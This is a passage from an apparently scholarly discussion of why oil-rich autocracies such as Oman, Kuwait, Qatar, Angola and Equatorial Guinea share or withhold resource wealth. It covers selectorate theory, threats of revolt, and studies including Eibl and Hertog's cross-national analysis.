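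Angola also suggests a problem with the worked example, in which supporters benefit from public spending like everyone else. Rich Angolans can get much of what they need abroad. Dos Santos was treated in a Barcelona hospital and died there in 2022. If the people in the coalition never use the country's hospitals, better hospitals do little to win their support, and even a fairly large coalition may demand only private goods.

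None of the three countries had a strong class of independent producers when the oil or gas money arrived. Most Portuguese settlers fled Angola around independence in 1975, and the new government took over many of their farms and businesses. In Equatorial Guinea, Obiang's uncle had driven out Spanish planters and wrecked the cocoa industry. Turkmenistan had been part of the Soviet Union, which allowed very little private ownership. By Acemoglu and colleagues' argument, the rulers therefore faced no group that, like Botswana's cattle owners, was expensive to buy off.

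### Kuwait's merchants and Qatar's princes

Before oil, Kuwait's ruler depended on the merchants who controlled pearling and trade. They lent him money and paid the taxes and customs duties he lived on, and in return they had influence over his decisions. Merchants' support could also help decide who ruled, because rival members of Gulf ruling families sought merchant allies when they fought over the throne (Kamrava, Nonneman and colleagues, 2016, *Ruling Families and Business Elites in the Gulf Monarchies*).

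Oil freed the ruler from needing the merchants' money, but he paid them anyway. Crystal (1990), in *State formation and oil*, describes an unspoken bargain in which the merchants withdrew from formal politics in exchange for wealth. Across the Gulf, rulers gave merchants public contracts and import licenses and protected them from foreign competition. Foreign companies working there needed a local partner, who received regular payments. In Kuwait the rulers also promised to keep their own relatives out of business.

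Qatar had much less trade than Kuwait, so its merchants were weaker. According to Crystal's chapter *Qatar* (1990), the ruler dominated the merchants far more thoroughly than in Kuwait but had a more troubled alliance with his large and quarrelsome family. He let relatives go into business and compete with the merchants. Family members overthrew the ruler in 1972 and again in 1995.

Much of the early oil money went to the groups in these coalitions. In Kuwait, much of it went to merchants through sales of overpriced land, and in Qatar a large part stayed with the ruling family. The coalitions are a weaker guide to what ordinary citizens received. A ruler can keep a bargain with a few hundred merchants without providing free hospitals for everyone else, and Qatar later became very generous even though its merchants were weak.

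Kuwait's rulers eventually broke their promise about business. By 2016 a son of the emir chaired KIPCO, a holding company with assets of about $32 billion. Kamrava and colleagues found that newcomers could break into the old families' markets only as partners or protégés of royals who were in business themselves. Depending on the ruling family in this way can make even a very rich man easy to replace. One of their examples was Mahmoud Haidar, the billionaire whose citizenship the Kuwaiti government later revoked.

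### Relatives who can depose the ruler

The ruling families are an important part of these coalitions. Herb's *All in the Family* (1999) calls the Gulf systems "dynastic monarchies" because the ruler's relatives hold most of the key offices of state. Relatives can help someone become ruler, keep him in power or depose him, so he gives them posts to secure their cooperation. The Saudi royal family used that power to depose King Saud in 1964. By contrast, the kings of Libya and Afghanistan kept relatives out of key positions, and both monarchies fell.

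In selectorate theory, a dynastic monarchy has a small winning coalition (W) drawn from a small selectorate (S), so the family should be expensive to keep loyal, much like Obiang's clan. That fits estimates that Gulf ruling families may still receive about a third of oil revenue. But under the theory, the ruler has no reason to pay anyone outside the family.

Herb's argument makes Gulf rulers' generosity harder to explain. He doubts that oil money buys much loyalty, because Gulf citizens think the oil already belongs to them and because those who receive less than others resent it. Iran, Iraq and Libya all had large oil incomes when revolutions overthrew their monarchies. If Gulf rulers stay in power because their families control the state, they could apparently save a lot of money by cutting benefits.

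Oman is another awkward case because it was stable and shared its oil money widely, even though, as Herb acknowledges, the sultan's family did not fill the senior offices. A dynastic coalition is therefore not necessary for generosity. Allen McDuffee, who reviewed the book, thought Oman might have been stable because the government bought off dissent, an explanation Herb doubted.

### Small coalitions with broad benefits

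Most of the Kuwaitis who receive government salaries, cheap electricity and housing have no part in choosing the emir. On the simplest reading of selectorate theory, Kuwait and Qatar should share their wealth less widely, more like Equatorial Guinea, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that monarchies typically have small selectorates and small winning coalitions.

The theory's founders presented broad statistical evidence for it in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. Countries with larger winning coalitions spent more on health and education and had higher immunization rates, longer lives and better access to clean water. Critics have attacked both this evidence and the theory's underlying model. The most thorough criticism comes from the political scientists Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson, who draw on cases in East Asia. In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and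 the Selectorate Theory* (2013), they argue that the theory cannot explain dictatorships that repress people while greatly improving their lives.

In the original selectorate model, people outside the selectorate can work less if taxes are too high, but they cannot revolt or otherwise threaten the ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolutions to the theory.

Even the revised model treats public goods as a single quantity, which includes clinics and schools but also coordination goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, that help people organize. A ruler in the model cannot provide more of one kind and less of the other, as real rulers often do. South Korea's military government expanded education while repressing labor unions, and China's leaders have raised incomes enormously while jailing dissidents. The Gulf monarchies are at least as good an example, since they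 offer free health care and tightly restrict political opposition.

Gallagher and Hanson also object that the model gives every member of the selectorate the same preferences, so that only the number of supporters matters. In the theory's data, China, Vietnam and North Korea had the same values of W and S for nearly the whole period, but North Korea stayed poor while China and Vietnam grew quickly after their reforms. China's leaders reformed the economy without enlarging the coalition much. They promoted provincial officials who gained from markets and foreign investment, and those officials then supported further reform.

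In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher (2012) accept that North Korea fits the theory closely. Its rulers depend on relatives, party officials and officers, and they protect these people at the expense of everyone else. But Taiwan and South Korea also had small coalitions in their early decades of growth. Their leaders worked with industrialists who wanted roads, ports and educated workers, so even a small coalition had reasons to support spending that helped the whole population.

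A similar argument could apply to Kuwait. Kamrava and colleagues point out that when Gulf citizens spent their government salaries and subsidies, the money returned to the business families. A merchant with the license to import cars gains when thousands of clerks can afford to buy them. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president owned a construction company, the ruling circle gained more from building projects than from nurses' pay. On this view, how a government spends its money depends as much on who is in the coalition as on how many members the coalition has.

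Merchants' interest in what citizens buy can make broad benefits cheaper for the ruler, but it cannot explain all of Kuwait's spending. Merchants have no obvious reason to prefer free electricity for citizens to larger contracts for themselves. If the ruler gives a family $100, the merchants might earn $20 from what it buys, but he could instead give them the $20 directly and keep the other $80.

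### Counting a coalition

The statistical evidence depends on measuring W and S, which is hard in a dictatorship. The 2003 book used an index built from general features of political systems that also indicate how democratic a country is. The political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone concluded that democracy, not coalition size, explained the book's results. The book's authors admitted that they had set up the original tests wrongly, but published new ones that they said supported the theory.

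Bueno de Mesquita later made a narrower claim about economic growth. In Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), a discussion at Harvard, he reported that coalition size had no significant effect on the growth rate, but that growth varied much more in countries with small coalitions. This fits the contrast between China and North Korea better than the book's finding that larger coalitions bring faster growth, but it also means that we can't predict much about how an economy will do from a small coalition alone.

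Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, try to avoid the old index by counting people in ethnic groups. They define the selectorate as the share of the population in groups that do not suffer political discrimination, and the winning coalition as the share in groups that have representatives in power. This could work well where parties follow ethnic lines. It might badly mislead in Equatorial Guinea, where most people belong to the president's ethnic group, the Fang. Counting all of them in the winning coalition would make one of the world's narrowest regimes look broad.

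Better data may not solve the problem. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a later article by Gallagher and Hanson, questions whether W and S mean much in autocracies where no formal rules govern how one leader replaces another. If a ruler falls only when his guards, cousins and bankers all lose confidence at once, there may be no fixed number of supporters to count. The article calls the theory a "blunt instrument" for understanding such regimes.

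### Citizenship as a private good

Defenders of selectorate theory can answer the Gulf problem in at least two ways. One is that a ruler with a small coalition has a surplus, which he may spend however he likes. In the Harvard discussion, Bueno de Mesquita gave "civic-minded projects" and Swiss bank accounts as two possible uses. On this account, the emir of Qatar and the president of Equatorial Guinea both have a surplus, but the emir prefers to spend his on things like hospitals.

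That may be true, but it leaves the difference unexplained. The theory would predict how much a ruler can keep, but what he does with it would depend on his character. Bueno de Mesquita also said in the Growth Lab discussion that some oil states have less corruption than their small coalitions would suggest because they have "tons of money" and do not need to be corrupt. Equatorial Guinea and Angola also had plenty of oil money, but their elites diverted a great deal of it.

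The better reply is that many Gulf benefits are private goods for a large group. Everyone in Kuwait benefits from clean air, but only citizens can get a ministry job or an interest-free housing loan, and citizens are a minority of residents in both Kuwait and Qatar. The government can also take these benefits away from an individual, as Kuwait has done by revoking citizenship. If the winning coalition includes most citizens, the ruler is paying his supporters, which fits the theory. Very high rents let him afford this, just as a budget of 1,000 let the ruler in the illustration keep making private payments to a larger coalition.

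Kuwait offers some support for this idea. Herb (2009) explains in *A Nation of Bureaucrats* that the country's elected parliament, the strongest in the Gulf, represented the interests of citizens who worked for the state, and that many saw it as an obstacle to private business. An emir who wanted laws passed therefore had some reason to keep public employees happy.

Citizens of the United Arab Emirates had little political voice, and Herb found that policy there favored business owners, especially the ruling families. Emirati citizens still received public jobs and generous services. A strong parliament can explain why Kuwait's government did less for private business, but it cannot be the main reason that Gulf rulers share wealth.

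The reply can also become circular. If everyone on a government salary counts as a member of the winning coalition, the ruler will always appear to be paying his coalition. To test the theory, researchers need separate evidence that he depends on the people he pays. He clearly depends on merchants who could finance a rival and relatives who could depose him, but it is less clear how a clerk at the electricity ministry could threaten him.

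In 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended parliament, so he no longer needed the votes of deputies who spoke for public employees. If those votes were the main reason for the salaries, he could then have cut the salaries. His government has tried to control allowances, but most Kuwaiti workers still have government jobs. He may be waiting, since the country's investment fund lets him put off difficult cuts for years. Or he may think that street protests by hundreds of thousands of unpaid clerks could do more damage than their deputies did in parliament.

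## The threat of revolt

The third explanation is that rulers share wealth because they fear street protests, especially when an organized movement could turn protests into a revolution. A clerk at Kuwait's electricity ministry, for example, cannot vote the emir out but can join a protest.

### When sharing pays

Cammett and colleagues' model gave the transfer that would stop citizens from revolting. Whether a ruler wants to pay it depends on what he stands to lose. Suppose holding power is worth V dollars to him. He loses power with probability p if he keeps all the rent, and with probability q if he shares some of it at a cost of C.

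- Keeping everything is worth (1 − p) × V.
- Sharing is worth (1 − q) × V − C.

Sharing is therefore the better choice when:

(p − q) × V > C

Oil rents make holding power more valuable, because whoever controls the government also controls the oil money. They also make it easier for a ruler to spend on the public. He can pay for both schools and his army, whereas a ruler without oil has to tax people or cut army spending to build schools, and either could get him overthrown.

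The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | p | q | V | Gain from sharing, (p − q) × V | Cost (C) | Does sharing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil state, no organized opposition | 2% | 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | No |
| Oil state, mass movement | 30% | 15% | $50 billion | $7.5 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Oil state, officers plotting a coup | 30% | 30% | $50 billion | $0 | $3 billion | No |
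| Poor state, mass movement | 30% | 15% | $5 billion | $0.75 billion | $3 billion | No |

A threat leads a ruler to share wealth only if sharing would reduce the threat. A ruler facing a coup is in as much danger as one facing a mass movement, but spending on hospitals does nothing to stop the officers plotting it.

If schools produce better-organized opponents, q is higher than p and the ruler never gains from sharing. Police and soldiers may also reduce the danger more cheaply than clinics do, or the ruler may pay for both.

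### Closing newspapers or opening clinics

Political scientists disagree about what an oil-rich ruler does when a revolt becomes more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, expect him to cut coordination goods such as a free press. Eibl and Hertog expect him to spend more on welfare, provided the threat comes from an organized mass movement that wants to take over the central government (a "center-seeking" movement).

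In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, public goods affect the risk of revolt in two ways. They make people more content, so there is less to gain from a revolution, but they also help people communicate and organize, so a revolution is more likely to succeed. People rebel if the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost of taking part. With invented numbers and a cost of 10, the middle case is the dangerous one:

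| Public goods | Chance of success | Gain from success | Expected gain | Do people rebel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |
| Some | 30% | 60 | 18 | Yes |
| Many | 60% | 10 | 6 | No |

A ruler in the middle row can make himself safe by moving up or down. Cutting public goods damages the economy, which hurts a ruler who relies on taxes but hardly affects one who relies on oil. A ruler who makes these cuts has to compensate his supporters for what they lose, which costs little if he has few of them. The cuts also make those supporters more loyal, because more of what they receive depends on keeping their place.

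A ruler who needs many supporters would have to compensate too many people for cuts in public goods, so he provides more public goods instead. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, revolt threatens rulers who need between 39 and 662 supporters. Of these, the rulers who need fewer than about 494 respond by cutting public goods. More oil or foreign aid typically widens the range in which cutting is the better choice.

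They tested the model on data from 108 countries from 1972 to 1994. Their index of coordination goods combined civil liberties, the number of radios per person, the number of general strikes and whether the government published its tax revenue. They counted the threat as growing if a country had more demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions than five years earlier.

In countries with the smallest coalitions and a growing threat of revolt, additional oil exports or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) over the next five years. In countries with large coalitions, oil and aid made no clear difference.

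This evidence supports the link between oil and repression better than it supports the role of threats. The theory predicted that oil would have no effect when unrest was falling, but the estimated effect was slightly larger in those years than when unrest was rising. General strikes also count as a sign of both freedom and danger, which makes the test harder to interpret.

More importantly, the index leaves out health care and schooling. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith exclude public health on purpose, because it does little to help people organize. But a ruler who fears revolt could close newspapers and still open clinics, so their results cannot show whether threatened oil rulers cut welfare.

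Niyazov of Turkmenistan, who had himself declared president for life in 1999, is cited as a ruler with oil or aid who responded to danger by concentrating power. His cuts to schools and universities suggest that he, at least, treated education as dispensable.

In their companion study of how long leaders last, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found better evidence that freedom to organize is dangerous for autocrats. They compared the effect of a free press with that of large earthquakes, which rulers cannot foresee and which bring displaced people together in camps. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake increased unrest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A change in the press from "not free" to "partially free" increased it slightly more.

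The same study estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest over three years increased an autocrat's risk of losing power by 20 to 30 percent. It also estimated that extra non-tax income worth 10 percent of GDP cut the risk by about half. For oil income alone, the estimated reduction was about 20 percent, and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also included foreign aid.

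Eibl and Hertog accept much of this reasoning when a regime faces no serious threat, and they expect an oil-rich regime in that position to become a narrow kleptocracy. A mass movement gives the regime a reason to share its wealth, because welfare can draw away the movement's supporters. Repression alone is risky, since soldiers may refuse orders or the violence may bring more people into the streets.

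### Sultan Said refuses to spend

Eibl and Hertog developed their argument from the case of Oman, where British diplomats kept unusually detailed records of what the rulers said in private. In the mid-1960s, just before oil transformed its finances, Oman was one of the poorest countries in the region. Most people could not read, and there was almost no infrastructure. Sultan Said bin Taimur was obsessed with avoiding debt and usually stalled the few health and education projects he began.

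In 1965 a rebellion broke out in Dhofar, Oman's southern region. It was a regional revolt at first, but in 1968 its leaders adopted Marxism and renamed their group the Popular Front for the Liberation of the Occupied Arabian Gulf. They now wanted to overthrow the governments of Oman and the neighboring sheikhdoms, so the movement had become center-seeking.

The rebels' main complaint was that Oman remained undeveloped while its oil income grew and people in nearby Gulf countries became better off. Hunger, oppression and the promise of progress mattered more to ordinary fighters than Marxist theory did.

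Said drew the opposite lesson from the one the rebels intended. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. In terms of the sharing condition, he believed that schools would make q higher than p. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

Others in the regime disagreed. The interior minister told the British in 1968 that the country needed to develop much faster, and Said's son Qaboos complained privately that his father was cut off from the people. By the end of 1969 the British consul general doubted that the sultan could survive beyond 1971.

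In 1969 a second group, the National Democratic Front for the Liberation of Oman and the Arabian Gulf, began organizing discontented young people across the country. It attacked the armed forces in the north in the first half of 1970, as the Dhofar rebels gained ground. British diplomats and members of the Omani elite feared an imminent takeover. That July, Qaboos deposed his father with British support.

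### What Qaboos did with the oil money

Within days of the coup, the new sultan ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies. The figures that Eibl and Hertog collected show how quickly the government changed its policy.

| Oman | Before or around the coup | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Total government spending | 20.6 million rials | 46 million (1971), more than 500 million (1975) |
| Defense and security | 75% of spending (1968) | 45% (1975) |
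| Schools | 3 (1970) | 68 (1973) |
| Pupils | 750 (June 1970) | 10,000 (end of 1970) |
| Clinics | 13 (1970) | 29 (1973) |

Even after the first big increase, in 1971, the government spent only 92 percent of its revenue. In 1972 spending rose by another 70 percent, and more than 40 percent of the total went to development projects, including schools and hospitals.

Qaboos funded both welfare and the military. Defense and security took 45 percent of the 1975 budget, or at least 225 million rials, nearly five times the government's total spending in 1971. Oil income was growing so fast that the military's share of the budget could fall while military spending rose sharply.

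The strategy seems to have worked. As early as 1970 a British dispatch reported that the beginnings of civilian government were winning Dhofaris back and splitting the rebels. The sultan also treated defectors generously. By 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels in Dhofar and suppressed the opposition networks elsewhere. The records don't show how much of this was due to clinics and how much to the army, because the government expanded both at once.

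The timing is strong evidence that oil money alone was not enough. Said's oil income was also growing, but he spent it mainly on defense. Qaboos explained his motive in 1971, when he told a British envoy that Oman's stability depended on rapid development. Diplomats may have misread him, but Eibl and Hertog point out that these diplomats had complained freely about his father in the same confidential reports and had no obvious reason to flatter the son.

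Said's case fits the theory poorly, however, because he faced a center-seeking revolt for two years and still refused to share. The threat led to welfare only because it frightened his relatives and foreign protectors into replacing him. Something similar happened in Abu Dhabi in 1966, when tribal leaders grew tired of Sheikh Shakhbut's reluctance to spend. His brother Zayed took over with British support and immediately began a large development program.

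The threat of mass revolt may therefore influence rulers partly through the people around them. Relatives who could lose everything in a revolution have a strong reason to remove a ruler who misjudges the danger, and in the Gulf they had the power to do it.

### Nationalists in Kuwait and Qatar

Eibl and Hertog found a similar pattern in the archives on other Gulf monarchies, where Arab nationalists threatened rulers in the 1950s and 1960s. Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, inspired many of these nationalists, and his radio broadcasts reached listeners across the region. Army officers had recently overthrown the kings of Egypt and Iraq, so Gulf rulers had good reason to worry.

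Kuwait's ruler, Ahmad al-Jaber, had an earlier warning in 1938, when a movement for an elected council challenged him. Until then he had shown little interest in public opinion. During the unrest he told a British official that he planned to improve education and health care, and some public services did expand.

The nationalist movement of the 1950s was much larger. In 1958 a rally to celebrate the union of Egypt and Syria reportedly drew 20,000 school students, in a country of barely 200,000 people. Jill Crystal wrote that fear that Arab nationalists could mobilize popular protests helped prompt the government's mass spending.

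The evidence from Kuwait is less precise than the evidence from Oman. Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim began spreading oil money soon after he became ruler in 1950, several years before the largest demonstrations. He may have acted because he remembered 1938 and saw what was happening elsewhere, but growing income and his own judgment could also explain the early spending. The later protests are better evidence for why the benefits became so broad.

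In Qatar, the threat of revolt came before wealth was widely shared. In 1955 the ruler felt he could not rely on his own police to control crowds, and British officials later warned that the unequal distribution of wealth could lead to revolution. During protests in 1963, demonstrators carried pictures of Nasser through the streets and urged bystanders to kiss them.

The Qatari ruler, Sheikh Ahmad, responded with a declaration that dealt mostly with material complaints. British officials noticed a "new found concern for the poorer sections of society", and public services expanded rapidly for the rest of the decade. But he kept spending heavily on his family, and there were worries about his extravagance and incompetence before his cousin Khalifa took over in 1972.

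This sequence helps explain why Qatar's rulers began to share more widely when they did, which rent per citizen could not explain. Rising oil income also contributed.

Bahrain shows that welfare can fail to calm a country. By 1964 its government devoted more than half of its spending to health and education, but unrest kept returning even after the oil boom of the 1970s. Eibl and Hertog call Bahrain a puzzle. It has less oil per citizen than Kuwait or Qatar, and its Sunni royal family rules a largely Shia population, so both the amount of money and the kind of grievances may matter.

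Rulers sometimes react to revolts in other countries too. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced more than $100 billion in new spending. Later that year, Qatar raised civil servants' pay by 60 percent. It had seen no comparable protests and had plenty of new gas income, so the pay rise may have been a precaution, a way to share that income, or both.

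### A comparison with countries that had no revolt

Every Gulf oil monarchy eventually faced a nationalist movement, so the group has no country without one to compare the others with. Eibl and Hertog therefore turned to data from around the world, beginning in 1950.

They used ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that asks experts to assess political conditions in each country. One rating, from 0 to 4, measures the strength of "anti-system movements", which have a mass base, work outside normal elections and want to change the political system fundamentally. They counted a country as threatened from the first year it scored at least 3, which means the movement posed a substantial threat to the regime.

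Leftist, rightist and religious movements counted as center-seeking, while movements that wanted independence or autonomy counted as separatist. A movement did not have to be violent to count, and only 14 percent of the years with a serious movement also had a civil war. A country counted as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 of oil rent per person and had begun production before 2000.

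The researchers then had to estimate what would have happened in each threatened country without the threat. They used a form of the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison from countries that had no such movement. In plain terms, it works like this:

1. Use the unthreatened countries to find trends that many countries share, such as the worldwide growth of schooling.
2. Measure how closely the threatened country followed each trend before its movement appeared.
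3. Project the country's path forward as if it had kept following those trends.
4. Subtract the projection from what really happened.

For example, if the method projected that 30 percent of teenagers would be in secondary school after 15 years and the real figure was 45 percent, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. The projection required at least ten years of data from before each threat.

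The study measured how equally people could get health care and children could get a good basic education, as well as enrollment in primary and secondary school. In oil-rich countries with center-seeking movements, access to both services became more equal over the following 15 years. Secondary enrollment was 15 percentage points higher by the end of that period than in comparable oil states without such movements. The effects usually took a few years to appear, perhaps because unrest disrupts services at first.

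Results for primary schools were mixed. Many countries, including poor ones, reached nearly full primary enrollment early, which left little room for improvement. Secondary schooling is a better test of a government's effort because it costs more and foreign donors have supported it less reliably. Enrollment is also a check on the other results, since the ratings of access to services and of threats come from the same expert project.

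| Type of movement | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Center-seeking | More equal health care and education, higher secondary enrollment | No consistent improvement |
| Separatist | No consistent improvement | Mostly worse in the main analysis, but not consistently in other tests |

Separatist movements did not have the same effect, which suggests that not all serious unrest leads to better services. The effect of mass movements also depended on oil, so rulers did not respond to them with welfare everywhere. This pattern fits the sharing condition, in which a ruler must have money and face a threat that welfare can reduce.

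A second statistical method, which measured oil rent on a continuous scale instead of dividing countries into two groups, gave broadly similar results. So did an analysis that excluded the Middle East and North Africa, which makes it unlikely that the Gulf monarchies alone produced the effect. Only the result for equal education became less certain in some versions.

When Eibl and Hertog separated leftist movements from religious and fascist ones, only the leftist movements led to clear improvements. Leftists usually demand redistribution, which a ruler can partly satisfy with hospitals and schools. A movement that wants religious law may care less about free clinics. But the group of religious and fascist movements was small and mixed, and Eibl and Hertog hesitate to draw firm conclusions from it.

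Repression increased after all four combinations of movement and income. Limited budget data also suggest that oil-rich governments facing center-seeking movements raised spending on both subsidies and policing. This fits the case of Oman, where Qaboos built schools and enlarged the army. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith could still be right about the press, because the two theories conflict only if a ruler must raise or cut all public goods together.

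### How much the test can show

Mass movements do not appear at random. People may rebel because public services are bad, so threatened countries may differ from others even before the threat emerges. Eibl and Hertog checked that the projections matched earlier trends, then ran the test with false dates for the threats and found no effect. They also argue that if services were already getting worse, a later improvement would be harder to detect.

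Oil may also prevent movements from forming. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), which covers autocracies from 1945 to 2013, found that nonviolent mass campaigns were less likely to begin where oil and gas revenue was higher. The oil states that did face a serious movement may therefore have had an unusually strong opposition or a government that was unusually bad at both sharing and policing.

School enrollment and access to clinics are also only indirect measures of what rulers decide. Better records of budgets and staff would help, but they are missing for many countries. There are few cases, particularly once the analysis divides them by oil wealth and type of movement. The researchers describe their theory as probabilistic, and Sultan Said is an exception to it.

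Their study cannot show whether an oil-rich ruler who faces no threat treats his people worse than a similar ruler without oil, because it compares oil states that faced a movement with oil states that didn't. The evidence that fear makes oil-rich rulers more generous is therefore stronger than the evidence that they plunder whenever they feel safe.

The effect disappeared when the analysis used income from minerals or foreign aid instead of oil rents. Those payments were usually much smaller, so rulers may have had too little to share. Without a better test, the result applies to oil and gas, not to every kind of easy income.

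### Who can seize the oil

Sarr and Wick (2010), in *Resources, conflict and development choices*, argue that the choice between welfare and repression depends on who would win a fight over the resource. In their model, a self-interested ruler can prevent conflict by strengthening the military or by investing in public goods such as roads and social services. Greater resource wealth makes him invest less in development if he is better than the population at seizing the resource, and more if he is worse at it.

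They found support for this in data from 57 countries over three decades, using soldiers per person as a proxy for the ruler's strength. Eibl and Hertog object that the test doesn't measure the opposition's strength. A ruler may have many soldiers because his opponents are dangerous, so a large army could mean either that he is secure or that he feels threatened.

The model fits Equatorial Guinea, where the oil lies offshore and President Obiang's opponents have never had much chance of capturing it. It fits Oman less well. The rebels there were strong enough to make welfare attractive to Qaboos, but he also kept investing heavily in the army rather than choosing between the two.

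Mazaheri (2017), in *Oil, Dissent, and Distribution*, looked at shorter-term changes in developing countries since 1990. Oil-rich countries with demonstrations or riots provided better water and sanitation than those without. Those with nonviolent mass movements also did better than those with violent ones. Mazaheri combined the statistics with a history of Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province, where most of the oil is, to see how protest and growing divisions between Sunnis and Shia affected public services.

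The result on violence seems to contradict Oman's experience, where armed rebels helped bring about an enormous expansion of services. Timing may explain the difference. Fighting destroys pipes and keeps engineers away, so services can get worse in the first years even if the government has decided to improve them.

A ruler who decides to share may have to share a lot. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) model a government that transfers part of an oil windfall. A large transfer can prevent conflict, but a small one can trigger it. In the model, direct payments to people prevent conflict best, although payments to local governments allow people to consume more.

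This could make limited sharing the worst choice for a ruler. In the sharing condition, a $500 million program might raise the risk of overthrow while a $3 billion program lowers it. A ruler who can't afford the larger program, or doubts it will work, may then prefer to spend nothing.

Military spending can also help prevent revolt in oil states. *Oil and Civil Conflict* examined 148 countries from 1960 to 2009 and found that higher military spending was associated with a lower risk of conflict in countries rich in oil and gas, but a higher risk in countries with few natural resources. Oil-rich rulers therefore have an alternative to welfare that appears to work better for them than for rulers of resource-poor countries.

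### Mercenaries in Equatorial Guinea

Some threats come from people who would never receive welfare. In 2004 police in Zimbabwe arrested Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, after a plane carrying him and about 60 mercenaries landed there (JURIST, *Equatorial Guinea president pardons convicted coup leader*, 2009). They planned to overthrow Obiang and replace him with Severo Moto, an opposition leader who lived in Madrid.

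The oil money made the plan attractive. Mann was reportedly to receive $15 million and security contracts if it succeeded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who is Simon Mann?*. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty in South Africa in 2005 to charges connected with the plot but denied knowing about a coup.

A court in Equatorial Guinea sentenced Mann to 34 years in prison in 2008. Gulf News' *Simon Mann jailed for 34 years for Equatorial Guinea coup plot* reported shorter terms for several other defendants. Obiang pardoned Mann in 2009.

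Better guards, informers and cooperation with other African governments would have discouraged men who hoped to make a fortune by seizing the government, but free clinics would not have. In the sharing condition, p may have been substantial, but p − q was close to zero. Greater popularity might have helped Obiang after a successful coup if citizens had been ready to resist Moto, but that is a weak reason to fund a national health service.

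Oil also makes coups more tempting for insiders, but a ruler can usually counter this threat with private goods. He can promote an ambitious general or give him a contract, and he can also imprison him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2023), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated the risks of revolution and coup from leaders' health and experience, economic conditions and existing institutions. They used those estimates to predict political change and found that leaders liberalize when the masses are the greater danger and tighten control when elites are.

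That finding concerns power, but the distinction also applies to welfare. Equatorial Guinea has had coup plots and a weak, divided opposition, much of it in exile. Obiang's uncle killed or drove out perhaps a third of the population before 1979, including many of the educated people who might have led a movement. Obiang has therefore had much more reason to watch his officers and relatives than to buy the goodwill of everyone else.

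### Separatists in Cabinda

Even a separatist movement with wide popular support may give the ruler little reason to share wealth with the whole country. Eibl and Hertog argue that separatists want to govern themselves, so better national services do not meet their main demand. Governments usually treat separatists as a military problem and sometimes withdraw public services as punishment.

Cabinda is Angola's most important example. A strip of the Democratic Republic of the Congo separates the province from the rest of the country, and some of Angola's richest oilfields lie off the province's coast. The Front for the Liberation of the Enclave of Cabinda (FLEC) has demanded independence since 1963, when Angola was still a Portuguese colony.

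Oil makes independence especially attractive in Cabinda. If the province's fields had supplied a third of Angola's oil exports in 2009, they would have earned about $14 billion, or roughly $20,000 for each of its 700,000 or so inhabitants. The figure for Angola as a whole was about $1,900 per person. Even if the government had divided the oil money equally among all Angolans, Cabindans would have received only about a tenth of what they seemed likely to gain from independence.

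The Angolan government could have spent much more in Cabinda alone. It has given the province a share of local oil taxes, usually put at about 10 percent, but many Cabindans consider this far too little. In Cordella and Onder's model, a small transfer like this might be worse than none, though nobody has shown that it worsened the conflict in Cabinda.

In practice the government has relied mainly on soldiers and on deals with individual leaders. It sent a large force to the province in 2002, after the civil war ended elsewhere. In 2006 it signed a peace agreement with one faction, whose leader, António Bento Bembe, became a minister. Other factions continued fighting, and in 2010 gunmen attacked a bus carrying Togo's national football team through the province, killing two people.

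Bento Bembe's post was a private good that divided the movement without requiring better hospitals in Luanda or anywhere else. The Cabinda case is therefore consistent with the global results for separatists. But it cannot explain Angola's poor services on its own, because UNITA, a much larger rebel movement, sought to take over the central government.

### Protectors from abroad

Foreign governments can make a ruler more or less likely to share resource wealth. They may press him to spend on his people because they want a stable ally, or they may protect him so well from revolt that he has no need to.

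British officials complained for years about Said's refusal to build schools and hospitals in Oman, supported the coup against him and supplied senior advisers to his son, Qaboos. Without Britain, Said might have stayed in power until the rebels won. But Eibl and Hertog note that Qaboos himself repeatedly asked for development projects, including after the British protectorate ended in 1971. British pressure also doesn't explain the timing of the change, since Said had resisted it for years before the rebellion threatened the rest of the country.

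Iran sent military help to Oman from late 1972, after Qaboos had made the main decisions about welfare. This help relieved some pressure on his budget from 1973, but his oil income was growing quickly enough to pay for more services without it.

When Kuwait became independent in 1961, Iraq claimed the whole country. Michael Herb has argued that Kuwait's ruling family accepted an elected parliament because it needed international support. The political scientist Sean Yom attributes the family's concessions mainly to pressure from Kuwaitis themselves. The two disagree mostly about why Kuwaitis gained some power. Other Gulf rulers shared oil money with their people without giving them that power.

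Yom also argues that a ruler with a powerful foreign protector can repress his opponents instead of building a broad coalition at home. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite a similar contrast in Africa, where French money helped the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire survive crises without reform, while Benin and Zambia became more democratic after international lenders withdrew support.

Eibl and Hertog tested whether foreign backing could explain their results. When they excluded regimes that relied on a foreign power to stay in office, center-seeking threats still led to better services in oil-rich countries. A separate analysis suggested that the effect was, if anything, stronger without foreign support. Oman's British advisers were therefore not necessary to the pattern, although there are too few cases to measure their influence precisely.

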